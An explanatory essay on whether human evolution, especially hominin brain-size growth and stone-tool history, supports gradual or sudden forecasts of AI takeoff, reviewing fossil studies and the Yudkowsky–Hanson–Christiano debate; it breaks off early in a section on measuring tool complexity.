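# Human evolution as an analogy for the emergence of machine intelligence, and its limits in AI forecasting

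## The comparison between human evolution and machine intelligence

People who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from human evolution. Over some seven million years, natural selection turned an ape into a species that does science, and before computers no other process had produced anything that could. Engineers are now trying to build comparable abilities into machines, and forecasters have drawn two opposite lessons for AI from the human case.

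The gradual argument is that our ancestors became intelligent in small steps over millions of years, and at no point did unintelligent parents raise an intelligent child, so machines will also become intelligent in small steps.

The leap argument starts from the same history. Within a few million years of splitting from the chimpanzee lineage, a short time in evolutionary terms, humans developed abilities far beyond those of any other animal. The conclusion is that machines will also leap ahead at some point.

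The leap argument has the better-known advocates. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 blog debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected a change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected one that would take between a few hours and a few years. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, from the same year, Yudkowsky called human brains "effectively discontinuous with chimpanzee brains". *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a later post, describes the leap argument as intuitively compelling, but its author moves only a little towards expecting a very fast change.

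The full argument for gradual change from human ancestors is harder to find. Hanson argued from economic history. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later took the gradual side but still gave a fast change about a one-in-three chance, argues mostly from the history of technology and admits that the chimpanzee example is awkward for his view. The plainest statement is *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, an opinion article that Scientific American published in November 2023, the week after the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The article notes that evolution is incremental and predicts that AI will probably advance incrementally too. But its example is the origin of many-celled life, whose machinery for sticking cells together and regulating genes arose gradually, and it mentions human ancestors only at the end, as a reason for hope.

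### One form, two conclusions

Both arguments have the same skeleton:

1. Evolution had property X.
2. The development of AI is like evolution in the respects that matter for X.
3. So the development of AI will have property X.

Gradualists argue that human intelligence emerged in small steps, while their opponents argue that it emerged in a leap. Both sides then add a second premise, that machine intelligence will emerge the same way. Fossils and stone tools are evidence about the first premise but not the second, which concerns how people build machines. A forecaster who establishes the first beyond doubt therefore still has most of the argument left to make.

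*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the difficulty of arguing from analogy with two joke arguments. In one, AI will be slow because it sits in a hard case like a turtle, and turtles are slow. In the other, AI will be fast because it is dangerous like a tiger, and tigers are fast. Turtles really are slow, but a hard computer case has nothing to do with how quickly software improves. Forecasters call trading comparisons in this way "reference class tennis". The only way to avoid it is to explain which feature of evolution produced a given outcome, and then check whether AI development shares that feature. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* uses this test to challenge the argument that AI, like humans, will undergo a "sharp left turn", a sudden explosion in its abilities. It accepts that human abilities shot up, but argues that they did so for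 reasons peculiar to evolution.

The analogy also has a more modest use. Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two imaginary observers who have watched life on Earth for billions of years and have never seen an intelligence. One thinks that the new "hominids", with their language, may design complex machines within centuries. The other finds this absurd because nothing like it has ever happened, and adds that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of the hominids' genes and so ought to do 95 per cent as well. When a reader asked in the comments how this was more than a surface analogy, the reply was that it was indeed a surface analogy, and that the debate would already be over if it proved anything. Another commenter called it a parable about possibility with no bearing on probability. That seems right. A single case is enough to show that a sudden change can happen, and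 the second premise hardly matters for that purpose. But anyone who argues that such a change is *likely* in machines needs the second premise to be true.

### The human family in outline

To follow the first premise, a reader needs the main dates of the period it covers. "Hominin" means any species, living or extinct, on the human side of the split from the chimpanzee line. Writers on AI often use the older word "hominid" for this group, though biologists now apply it to all the great apes as well. "Ma" means million years ago, and "ka" means thousand years ago. All dates are approximate.

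| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 Ma | The human and chimpanzee lines separate |
| 3.9–2.9 Ma | *Australopithecus afarensis*, an upright walker with many ape-like features, lives in East Africa |
| 2.8 Ma | Oldest known fossils of *Homo*, the genus that includes living people |
| 2 Ma | *Homo erectus* appears, and later spreads over much of Africa and Asia |
| 400–40 ka | Neanderthals live in Europe and western Asia |
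| 300 ka | Oldest known remains of *Homo sapiens* |
| 12 ka | Farming begins |

The fossil date for a species is the age of the oldest specimen found, and the species may be much older. Researchers rely heavily on genetics for the splits between lineages. Joshua Akey, who studies the human genome at Princeton University, told Smithsonian Magazine that genetics shows the order of events well but dates them imprecisely.

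Human evolution branched, although the table makes it look like a ladder. *New discoveries of Australopithecus and Homo from Ledi-Geraru, Ethiopia* (Villmoare, Delezene and colleagues, 2025) describes teeth of both genera from a single site. According to EarthSky, the two lived side by side there between 2.8 and 2.6 million years ago, and the *Australopithecus* seems to belong to a previously unknown species. ScienceAlert quotes Kaye Reed, a member of the team, as saying, "Human evolution is not linear; it's a bushy tree." Much later, *Homo sapiens* lived at the same time as Neanderthals and the Denisovans, a group that researchers know from its DNA and a handful of bones and teeth. All three had a common ancestor, but nobody is sure which species it was.

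Hominin fossils arranged by age include our cousins as well as our ancestors, which complicates extrapolation from them. A rise in brain size across the series could come from one species changing or from small-brained species dying out. The chimpanzee is also a cousin and has had the same seven million years to change since its lineage split from ours. The "transition from chimp to human" that people argue about is therefore shorthand for a transition from an extinct ape, which probably resembled a chimpanzee in some ways but not others.

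### Three meanings of "gradual"

Somebody who calls the growth of intelligence gradual may mean any of these:

- There is no sharp boundary between having the trait and lacking it.
- The trait changes at a low rate.
- The trait's effects on the world do not jump.

People move from one of these claims to another without noticing, but heating water in a kettle shows that they are separate. As a litre of water warms from 20 °C, no particular degree divides cold from hot, so there is no sharp boundary between them. How quickly it warms depends on the power of the element. Ignoring heat lost to the room, a two-kilowatt element brings the water to 100 °C in just under three minutes, while one with a tenth of the power takes almost half an hour. At either power, the temperature rises steadily, but the kettle's whistle is silent at 60 °C and 80 °C and sounds only near the boil, so a gradual change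 can have a sudden effect. Slow change can also cross a sharp boundary, since liquid and vapour are different states however weak the element.

For hominins, the three claims require different evidence. Whether there was a boundary between having language and lacking it depends partly on what counts as language. The rate of change can be measured, for instance from the size of fossil skulls. Evidence of effects comes from what each species did to its surroundings. *Homo erectus* probably had some language and certainly had no mathematics, and it spread widely without dominating the planet as people do now. Farming, cities and writing all appeared within the last 12,000 years, less than 0.2 per cent of the time since the human lineage split from that of chimpanzees.

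The claim that hominin minds changed continuously is therefore consistent with the claim that their effects jumped. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, makes this distinction in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, where it words the argument for a leap as saying that the human case suggests a discontinuity "in returns, if not in intelligence itself". The first premises of the gradualist argument and the leap argument can both be true if one is about minds and the other is about what minds achieved. Their conclusions about machines conflict only if they concern the same quantity, and often they do not.

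*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* uses a hypothetical AI to show how steady growth can look sudden. The AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. It grows at the same rate in the year it goes from 5 to 15, when somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, as in the year it goes from 66 to 200, when society changes completely. Getting from 0.1 to 66 takes almost six years, so an observer without the right measure would remember six dull years and then an upheaval. IQ tests rank people against one another, so tripling an IQ has no strict meaning, but the example still illustrates the effect.

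Economic effects can also lag behind ability. Yudkowsky's example is the self-driving car, which may work well for years before a government allows it on the road. During those years, it would barely show up in economic statistics.

### AGI, takeoff and discontinuity

Three terms from AI forecasting come up constantly in these arguments, and each hides a choice of what to measure.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks, though "roughly" and "most" remain vague. *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of about 75 years of visions of AGI, concludes that AGI is "more a worldview than technology". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* points out that people have made themselves the standard and keep changing the definition. *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills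 of the singularity*, a 2026 article in The Decoder, reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, thinks AGI is possible within five years. Yann LeCun, another prominent researcher quoted there, doubts that today's language models are on the right path and cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. By that test, a machine could pass many exams and still not count as intelligent, so the two men might disagree about whether the same machine is AGI.

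Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability or effect. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, the cautious forecast in this debate, is that world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows just under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, which most economists would call an explosion.

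A discontinuity is progress far above what extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted. AI Impacts measures its size as the number of years of progress at the old rate that would have produced the same improvement. In computer chess, the group finds a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007. Discontinuities of more than about ten years seem to be rare in technology, and the group had verified around five when it wrote its page. It separately counts cases where a measure rises above zero for the first time, because this method treats any first step from zero as infinitely large, so even trivial new products would qualify.

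Under these definitions, progress can be fast without being discontinuous. The imaginary machine that triples its IQ every year shows no discontinuity in IQ, because anyone who knew the trend could have predicted every value, but it does produce a discontinuity in its effects on society. So a claim that AI progress will be "discontinuous" is incomplete without a specified measure.

People sometimes hope to use human evolution to forecast when AGI will arrive, which requires a definition of AGI precise enough to give its arrival a date. Others want to forecast how long the takeoff will last, and much practical planning depends on that. In a slow takeoff, people can test machines a little below human ability, see what goes wrong and involve governments. In a fast takeoff, the safety work has to be ready beforehand, without trial and error.

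Others ask whether AI will be one system that outpaces everything else or many systems spread through firms and institutions. The article in Scientific American predicts that hybrids, such as a company with a human owner and machine-run operations, will appear before any separate civilisation of robots.

The remaining forecasts concern AI's consequences. Hassabis compares the arrival of AGI to ten industrial revolutions. A darker and very common forecast is that AI will be to us what we are to chimpanzees, far more powerful and beyond our understanding. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that this is in many ways a false analogy. He sees the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans as, in an important sense, a step from zero to one, which cannot happen twice. His objection leaves open when AI will arrive and how quickly it will improve, but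 it implies that even a machine that outdid people at most things would not be to us what we are to chimpanzees.

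## How brain size grew in hominins

Brains rot but skulls sometimes survive, so the main evidence on whether hominin minds changed in small steps is endocranial volume, the space inside the skull. *From fossils to mind* points out that this measure slightly overstates brain size, because fluid, membranes and blood vessels also take up space.

### Measuring and dating skulls

Sediment can fill a buried skull and harden into a cast of its inside, known as an endocast. Where that has not happened, anatomists make a cast themselves. They used to find a cast's volume by measuring how much water it displaced, but now they more often compute the volume from a scan of the skull. Occasionally the methods disagree badly. For a skullcap from Ngawi in Java, water displacement gave 870 cubic centimetres (cm³) and scanning gave 959. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and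 human evolution*, report this case but suspect that the condition of the skull usually matters more than the method, because many skulls are crushed or incomplete and researchers have to reconstruct them. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* considers volume estimates reliable on the whole but is more doubtful about reading the brain's folds from a cast, so size is most of what researchers have to work with.

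Researchers usually date a fossil from the material around it, such as layers of volcanic ash above and below. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, puts the typical standard error at 5 to 8 per cent of the age. For a skull 1.5 million years old, that is 75,000 to 120,000 years either way, or about 3,000 to 4,500 generations.

The averages below come from Tattersall and colleagues. The average chimpanzee, for comparison, has about 405 cm³.

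| Species | Rough dates | Mean volume (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 Ma | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–2.9 Ma | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 Ma | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (early African *H. erectus* to some) | 2–1.5 Ma | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 Ma | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600–200 ka | 1,227 | 6 |
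| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 400–40 ka | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, before farming | before 12 ka | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | over 500 |

Several of these averages are based on only a few skulls, so one new find could change them. The broad pattern is more certain. Brains barely grew for roughly the first three million years, and most of the increase came with *Homo*. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* finds that the australopiths (*Australopithecus* and its relatives) had about the brain size expected for their weight, based on other primates. Brain size began to rise steeply above that expected level with *Homo*, around 2.5 million years ago.

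### The average rate

From *Australopithecus afarensis* to living people, brain volume roughly tripled in about 3 million years. At a constant percentage growth rate, it would have doubled about every 1.9 million years. At 27 years per generation, 3 million years is about 111,000 generations, so brain volume would have grown by about 0.001 per cent per generation. In a brain of 450 cm³, that is about 4.5 mm³, or a tenth of a drop of water.

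Gingerich reaches a similar figure by a different method. He combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of brain volume, which gives a doubling every 1.7 million years. He took the standard deviation among modern people, about 10 per cent, from old collections of brain weights. The average change per generation was therefore about a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation.

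For brain size, that supports the gradualist's claim that there was no sharp boundary. But an average over 111,000 generations is weak evidence of what happened in any particular thousand of them. Palaeontologists have argued for decades over whether hominin brains grew steadily or by punctuated equilibrium, in which short bursts of change interrupt long standstills. Proponents of punctuated equilibrium usually connect the bursts with the origin of new species.

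### Where the rise came from

Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018), in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, thought the two camps were often answering different questions. Some researchers had studied a single lineage (a line of ancestors and descendants), while others had studied all hominins together, and a trend at one level need not exist at the other.

Their data were published volumes for skulls from between 3.2 and 0.5 million years ago, comprising 94 fossils from 13 species according to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*. They worked with logarithms, so that growth from 400 to 800 cm³ counts for as much as growth from 800 to 1,600. They made no correction for body size, because estimating a dead hominin's weight adds errors of its own. Then they sorted the skulls into intervals of 200,000 years and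 compared six models of how the average changed from one interval to the next:

- a random walk, in which rises and falls are equally likely;
- gradualism, in which the steps vary but lean in one direction;
- stasis, in which the average fluctuates around a fixed value;
- stasis at one level and then at another, the punctuated pattern;
- stasis followed by a random walk;
- stasis followed by gradualism.

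Gradualism fitted best by a wide margin, even though the comparison penalised models for extra complexity. The result held when the researchers shifted the intervals, changed their length, allowed for dating errors or removed ten badly damaged skulls.

But an average also rises when a small-brained species dies out. If one species has brains of 500 cm³ and another has brains of 900 cm³, their average is 700 cm³. It rises to 900 cm³ when the first species disappears, though neither species' brain size has changed. The arrival of a large-brained species also raises the average.

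Du and colleagues therefore separated the sources of the rise, this time using 300,000-year intervals. Where a lineage was present in two neighbouring intervals, they counted the difference between its average brain sizes as change within the lineage. They attributed the rest of the rise to species appearing or disappearing. Specialists disagree about how many species the fossils represent, so the team repeated the calculation with two lists of species. Change within lineages accounted for 88 per cent of the rise with the shorter list and 64 per cent with the longer one.

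The causes of the increase also changed over time. Around 2 million years ago, much of the rise in average brain size came from the appearance of *Homo* and the disappearance of small-brained australopiths in southern Africa. The average also rose when *Paranthropus*, a big-toothed side branch, disappeared from eastern Africa about 1.4 million years ago. Growth within lineages was the main cause from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago, from 1.1 to 0.8 million years ago, and after 0.5 million years ago. New finds will probably change some of these dates.

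### Why a slow rise suggests bursts and pauses

The same team asked whether ordinary natural selection, acting steadily, would produce growth at the observed rate. Their formula for 300,000 years is:

(1 + 0.28 × 0.00006)^11,110 ≈ 1.2

The strength of selection, 0.28, is the median from a large compilation of studies of physical traits. It means roughly that an individual 10 per cent above average in a trait leaves 2.8 per cent more offspring. The evolvability of brain size, 0.00006, is the proportion by which brain size would shift in one generation under selection of strength 1, estimated from living people. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 0.0017 per cent per generation. Over 300,000 years, or 11,110 generations of 27 years, this compounds to a brain 20 per cent larger.

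Observed growth within lineages was below 20 per cent in every interval except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. This shortfall compounds over time. Steady selection of this strength for 3 million years would have multiplied brain volume by about six and a half, to nearly 2,900 cm³, more than twice the size of ours.

On this calculation, the puzzle is why human brains grew so slowly. To match the average growth within lineages, Du and colleagues would have had to halve the strength of selection to 0.14, a value indistinguishable from zero in the compiled studies. Genetic drift, the random change in a population's traits from one generation to the next, could have changed brain size this fast, but drift has no preferred direction, and brains kept getting larger. The team proposes that selection favoured larger brains only some of the time, and that brain size stayed the same or drifted in between.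 If selection of ordinary strength had operated for about half of each interval, the total would match the observed growth.

Nobody can see such episodes in the fossils. A burst of growth lasting 10,000 years, or some 370 generations, would fit inside the dating error of a single skull. At a resolution of 100,000 years or so, a series of such bursts would look like continuous growth.

The inference that selection came in bursts is plausible but not certain. It relies on one estimate of evolvability, taken from living people and applied to australopiths. If the true figure were half as large, steady selection would fit the fossils well. And although weak selection is hard to detect in a field study, it may still have persisted for 11,000 generations.

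Whether the growth was "fast" also depends on the comparison. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between humans and great apes* reports that human skulls have changed in shape about twice as much as they would have if all apes had evolved at the same rate. Our lineage can therefore be fast compared with other apes and still slow compared with what selection can produce. *Evolving a Field* also criticizes anthropologists who treat the speed of brain growth as obvious, and argues for comparing it with the rates expected from evolution without selection.

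### The pattern depends on the time scale

Gingerich tested the effect of time resolution. He sorted his 233 skulls into intervals of 100,000 years, about as precisely as anyone can date them, and found four phases. Brain size was nearly stationary from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million, was stationary again until 0.7 million and then rose until about 10,000 years ago. These boundaries are approximate, and some phases overlap by several hundred thousand years.

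He then repeated the analysis with other intervals. At 50,000 years, he could no longer distinguish the two rising phases from random wandering. At 200,000 years, the rising phases were clearly directional, but the two standstills looked random. A single line fitted to all the skulls necessarily shows steady growth. Because the same skulls give different patterns at different resolutions, any claim that brain growth "was gradual" should specify the resolution.

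This bears on the result of Du and colleagues, who compared six models using intervals of 200,000 years. Gradualism fit best, and still did when they changed the interval, but none of the models allowed more than one change of pattern. They therefore did not test Gingerich's four phases of standstill, rise, standstill and rise. The two studies also disagree directly about the period between 1.1 and 0.8 million years ago, when Gingerich finds no growth in brain size and Du and colleagues find growth within lineages.

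*Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* casts even more doubt on steady selection. It fits six models of evolutionary change to landmarks on the skulls of early *Homo* and the lineages leading to Neanderthals and modern humans. For the braincase, models of random change and stasis fit best, which leaves only a limited role for gradual selection in one direction. However, the study sorts its fossils into just eight groups, which makes a slow trend hard to tell from a random walk. Landmarks also record a skull's shape, which can stay much the same while its volume grows.

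### Growth within species

The most thorough recent analysis is *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024). Encephalization is growth of the brain relative to the body. The team collected 285 skulls covering about 7 million years and asked whether relative brain size rose within each species or from one species to the next.

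Closely related species share inherited traits, so they aren't statistically independent. Correcting for this requires a family tree, and nobody knows the right one. The team therefore generated many plausible trees from anatomy, DNA and dates, and drew 1,000 at random. It also made 1,000 versions of the data. In each version, it gave every skull a random age within its possible range and randomly assigned each skull of disputed identity to one of the species specialists have proposed for it. 184 of the 285 skulls had no body weight estimate, so the team drew one from the range known for the species, taking age and region into account where it had enough fossils.

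The main step is to split each skull's date into two numbers, the average date of its species and the skull's distance from that average. If brains grew mainly when new species arose, brain volume should correlate with the species' average date. If they grew within species, the later skulls of a species should be bigger than its earlier ones. The team required an effect to be statistically significant in at least 95 per cent of the 1,000 runs. Growth within species met that standard, but the species' average date and the number of times a lineage had split before reaching a given species did not. The number of splits should have predicted volume if the splits themselves brought larger brains.

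There is no trend between species once the analysis accounts for body weight and ancestry, even though *Homo sapiens* has a larger brain than *Australopithecus*. A new species starts with roughly the relative brain size its parent species had reached and continues from there, so growth within species adds up along the branches of the evolutionary tree.

Puschel and colleagues also found that the growth sped up. Brain size increased only slightly over time within early species such as *Australopithecus africanus*, faster within *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, and fastest within Neanderthals. The correlation between a species' rate of increase and its date was 0.74. However, *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in *Brain & Cognition* that found brain growth slowed about 300,000 years ago.

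With 285 skulls but only 21 groups in the species list, the data are much better suited to detecting a trend within species than between them. The team found no link between brain size and body weight within species, but it filled in missing body weights with random draws, which would tend to blur any such link. However, the link is also weak in large samples of living people, macaques and apes, and another way of filling the gaps gave the same result.

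Both studies find that most of the growth happened within lineages. Du and colleagues attribute between 12 and 36 per cent of it to species appearing and dying out, whereas Püschel's team thinks that change within species seems to explain all of it. They disagree partly because they measure different things. When *Paranthropus* died out, the average brain size of the surviving hominins rose, and Du and colleagues count that rise. Püschel's team follows change along the branches of the family tree, so its analysis leaves the rise out, because the extinction changed nothing along the branch that leads to us. Their disagreement about new species is harder to explain. Du and colleagues find that new species tend to arrive with larger brains than the existing average, while Püschel's team finds no effect of splitting once the model includes body weight.

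The acceleration is less of a contradiction, because Du and colleagues' data end half a million years ago, before most of the skulls from the species whose brain size increased fastest.

Püschel's team presents its result as evidence against punctuated equilibrium, and it does count against the idea that brains grew when species split and then stopped growing. But the method fits a straight line to brain size over time within each species, and a straight line fits a series of small steps about as well as it fits steady growth. The analysis therefore can't rule out the bursts and pauses that Du and colleagues infer, which would take place within species.

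### Tattersall's objection

Ian Tattersall, a palaeoanthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, has long argued that the smooth curve of rising hominin brain size is an illusion. In *An Evolutionary Framework for the Acquisition of Symbolic Cognition by Homo sapiens*, Tattersall (2008) prints the usual graph and warns that its points are averages over an unknown number of lineages. He thinks the apparently steady growth probably reflects the success of larger-brained species at the expense of smaller-brained ones. *Through Time and Across Traits* traces a stricter version of this view to Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, who introduced punctuated equilibrium. In their view, nobody had detected gradual change within any hominin species, and the whole trend came from the sorting of species that hardly changed.

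Both statistical studies can test this because each used more than one list of species. Du and colleagues found that the share of growth within lineages fell from 88 to 64 per cent when they recognised more species. Tattersall would predict a fall, but growth within lineages still accounts for more than half of the rise. Püschel's team ran 24 variants of its models, including some with alternative classifications, and none changed the main result.

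Two of the variants that Püschel's team describes merge species, combining *Homo habilis* with a near relative and the various forms of *Homo erectus* with one another. Merging cannot test Tattersall's concern that the fossils contain more species than anyone has yet recognised. A longer list of species might reduce the 64 per cent further.

How much of the growth in brain size on Java happened within a species depends on how the fossils are classified. The oldest skulls, from Sangiran, average 917 cm³, the younger ones from Sambungmacan average 986 cm³, and the youngest, from Ngandong, average 1,148 cm³. If they all belong to *Homo erectus*, this is a clear case of growth within a species. If the people of Ngandong were a separate species, as Tattersall and colleagues think possible, much of the increase came with the arrival of a new species. With enough reclassification, almost any trend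 could be described as a succession of unchanging species, and it would then be hard to say what fact about the animals was in dispute.

The African fossils support Tattersall better. Skulls assigned to *Homo ergaster* or early African *Homo erectus* show no consistent growth in brain size between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. One from Olduvai, 1.2 to 1.4 million years old, held 1,067 cm³, while one from Olorgesailie, about 900,000 years old, held only 700 to 800 cm³. Yet Tattersall accepts that brains grew independently in at least three lineages, those of *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. His objection therefore makes the smooth curve a less reliable picture of any one lineage, and it probably means that more of the growth came from species replacing each other, but it doesn't rule out growth within lineages. It also does little to support the leap argument,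 because nothing in these data suggests that a new species with a larger brain arose in a single generation.

### Brain size as a measure of intelligence

All of this concerns volume. The arguments about AI concern ability, and getting from one to the other takes a further assumption.

Comparisons between living species give some support to the idea that brain volume measures intelligence. In *The ten-million-year explosion*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2023) use a score for general ability in primates, based on how often researchers have reported behaviours such as tool use, deception and social learning. The score rises with brain volume across 68 living species. They use this relationship to estimate scores for extinct primates, including hominins, and conclude that general ability rose most after the human and gorilla lineages split. These estimates assume that brain volume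 measures intelligence in extinct species, so they can't serve as evidence that it does.

They also describe an older attempt, which shows that this approach can give odd results. Beran and colleagues gave a learning test to 116 animals from 12 primate genera and derived a formula for the score: 0.05 times cranial capacity, minus 7.2. The formula gives a Neanderthal 64 and a living human 59, using the average capacities above. In the animals tested, body size predicted the scores slightly better than cranial capacity did.

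The anthropologist Schoenemann notes that the most common way to correct brain size for body size is Harry Jerison's encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain size by the size expected for its weight. The quotient is uncertain for fossils because their weight is usually a guess, and it also depends on which animals are used to calculate the expected size. Among non-human primates, uncorrected brain size seems to predict cognitive performance better than corrected brain size does.

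Two species are exceptions to the growth in hominin brain size. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago, about when the oldest known *Homo sapiens* lived, and its two measured skulls average 512 cm³. *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain of 426 cm³ only about 100,000 years ago, smaller than the average for *Australopithecus afarensis* three million years earlier. Gingerich leaves both out of his analysis because they are so unlike the lineage leading to us, and Tattersall doubts that either belongs in *Homo*. Those choices are defensible for tracing our own ancestry, but the familiar curve therefore covers only lineages whose brains grew and doesn't show how brain size changed across hominins in general.

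Neanderthal brains averaged 1,415 cm³, larger than those of people today. Ten of the later Neanderthals averaged 1,567 cm³, compared with 1,499 cm³ for *Homo sapiens* of the same broad period. Yet few researchers would infer that Neanderthals were cleverer than we are. Within our own species, brain scans show a weak positive correlation, about 0.2 to 0.3, between brain volume and intelligence test scores, so volume accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores.

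The brain may have shrunk recently. The average for *Homo sapiens* today is 11 per cent below the average before farming, a decline that Tattersall and colleagues attribute to more economical symbolic thought. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues argued in 2021 that the reduction was sudden and took place within the last 5,000 to 3,000 years. They proposed that people in large, cooperative societies can rely on one another's knowledge, and drew a parallel with ants. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed parts of the same data the following year and found no reduction in that period. DeSilva's team has since replied that the shrinkage is real, while calling for more work on when and why it happened. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* models the growth of the brain in steps of 11,500 years and produces a late decline of only about 20 grams, which begins some 180,000 years ago, long before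 the period in dispute.

Around the time people were building the first cities and learning to write, their brains were either getting smaller, if DeSilva's dates are right, or staying about the same size, if Villmoare and Grabowski are right. In both cases, the largest change in what humans could do happened without brain growth.

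## How stone tools and other technology became more complex

Stone tools are the other long record of what hominins could do. Stone does not rot, and hominins threw it away in large amounts for about three million years, so archaeologists can compare toolmakers who lived a hundred thousand generations apart.

Archaeologists call the craft of making stone tools knapping. A knapper strikes a block of stone, called the core, with a hammerstone to break off a sharp-edged piece, called the flake. Methods differ in what the knapper does before striking and in whether the flake or the core is the product.

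### Four ways to make a tool

Oldowan toolmaking, the oldest well-established kind, needs little preparation. The knapper holds a stone core in one hand, hits it near an edge with a hammerstone, then turns it to find another usable edge and hits it again. The flakes are the main product, and cut marks on animal bones show that hominins used them to butcher carcasses. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the oldest Oldowan site, Nyayanga in Kenya, to about 2.9 million years ago. *Paranthropus* teeth were found with the tools, so these toolmakers may have been evolutionary cousins rather than our ancestors.

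An older claim comes from Lomekwi 3, also in Kenya, where excavators reported large flakes and pounding tools about 3.3 million years old. Key accepts the site as the start of the archaeological record, but other archaeologists doubt that the stones lay in the dated layer. The claim still has some statistical support. The oldest known example of a practice is almost never the first, and the spacing of the oldest known sites gives a rough idea of how much earlier the practice began. From this spacing, Key estimates that the Oldowan began between 3.44 and 3.15 million years ago, a range that includes Lomekwi's date, but concedes that these figures are more precise than the dates used to calculate them.

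A handaxe, the typical tool of the Acheulean, is a piece of stone that a knapper shapes on both faces. The knapper roughs out an elongated form with hard blows, then works around the edge, taking thinner flakes off each face until the two meet in a long cutting edge. For the finest handaxes, the knapper also prepares the platform, the surface that the hammer will hit, by chipping it lightly until it has the right bevel and position. Dietrich Stout, an anthropologist who makes such tools himself, told Emory University (2021) that this detailed work is "very different from just slamming the core hard to break off a flake".

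Handaxes first appear in East Africa about 1.76 million years ago. Platform preparation on handaxes dates to only about 500,000 years ago, so making a late handaxe can involve a skill that making an early one did not.

In the prepared-core method, of which Levallois is the best-known form, the flake is again the product, but the knapper determines its shape before striking it off. The knapper first removes flakes from around the edge of the core, shaping its upper face into a low dome that slopes away at the sides and the far end. They then chip off small pieces to prepare the platform, the surface they will strike. One well-placed blow detaches a large flake, which ends before the edge of the core because of the slope. The knapper has to restore the dome to get another flake of the same kind.

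According to Key, Levallois flaking in South Africa and Kenya dates to between 320,000 and 280,000 years ago. But toolmakers were using a similar method to make blanks for handaxes by 400,000 years ago, and some South African cores from about 900,000 years ago show planned, standardised removal of large flakes. The starting date for the technique therefore depends on how much planning counts as preparing the core.

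A hafted tool has at least two parts. The maker knaps a stone point or blade, shapes a wooden or bone handle, and joins them, often with an adhesive that also takes skill to use. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first such tools in the late Acheulean, between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. The range is so wide because handles and glue seldom survive. The paper also describes joining the parts as especially hard to learn by watching.

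### Long periods with little change

Hominins made Oldowan flakes for about 1.1 million years, or some 42,000 generations, before the first known handaxes. Handaxes then remained the characteristic tool for about another 1.4 million years. Farming began only about 440 generations ago.

In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the dated record of Africa's Oldowan sites large enough, relative to the rest of the record, to suggest that hominins lost the craft of making stone tools and later reinvented it. This fits a single tradition passed down without a break, but it would also fit a craft so easy to rediscover that somebody was always practising it.

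The phrase "little change" also needs qualification. Paige (2022) argues in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* that archaeologists have never defined labels such as "Oldowan" and "Acheulean" consistently, so one label can cover a great deal of variation and make a period look more static than it was. Other technologies also appeared while the handaxe stayed in use. Key's review dates the regular manufacture of bone tools to 1.5 million years ago and barbed bone points to 800,000 years ago. Hominins may have used fire between 1.5 and 1 million years ago and certainly did by 780,000 years ago. Wooden structures, digging sticks and spears existed by at least 400,000 years ago. Each of these dates is a minimum, and one new site can move it by hundreds of thousands of years.

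### Counting the steps

Most people would agree that a Levallois flake is more complex than an Oldowan one, but measuring the difference requires a unit. *Measuring the complexity of lithic technology* (Perreault, Brantingham and colleagues, 2013) proposes the procedural unit, a manufacturing step that doesn't overlap with any other and makes a distinct contribution to the finished form. It applies this unit to 13 assemblages (collections of tools from one layer or site) and finds that complexity rose through the Old Stone Age.

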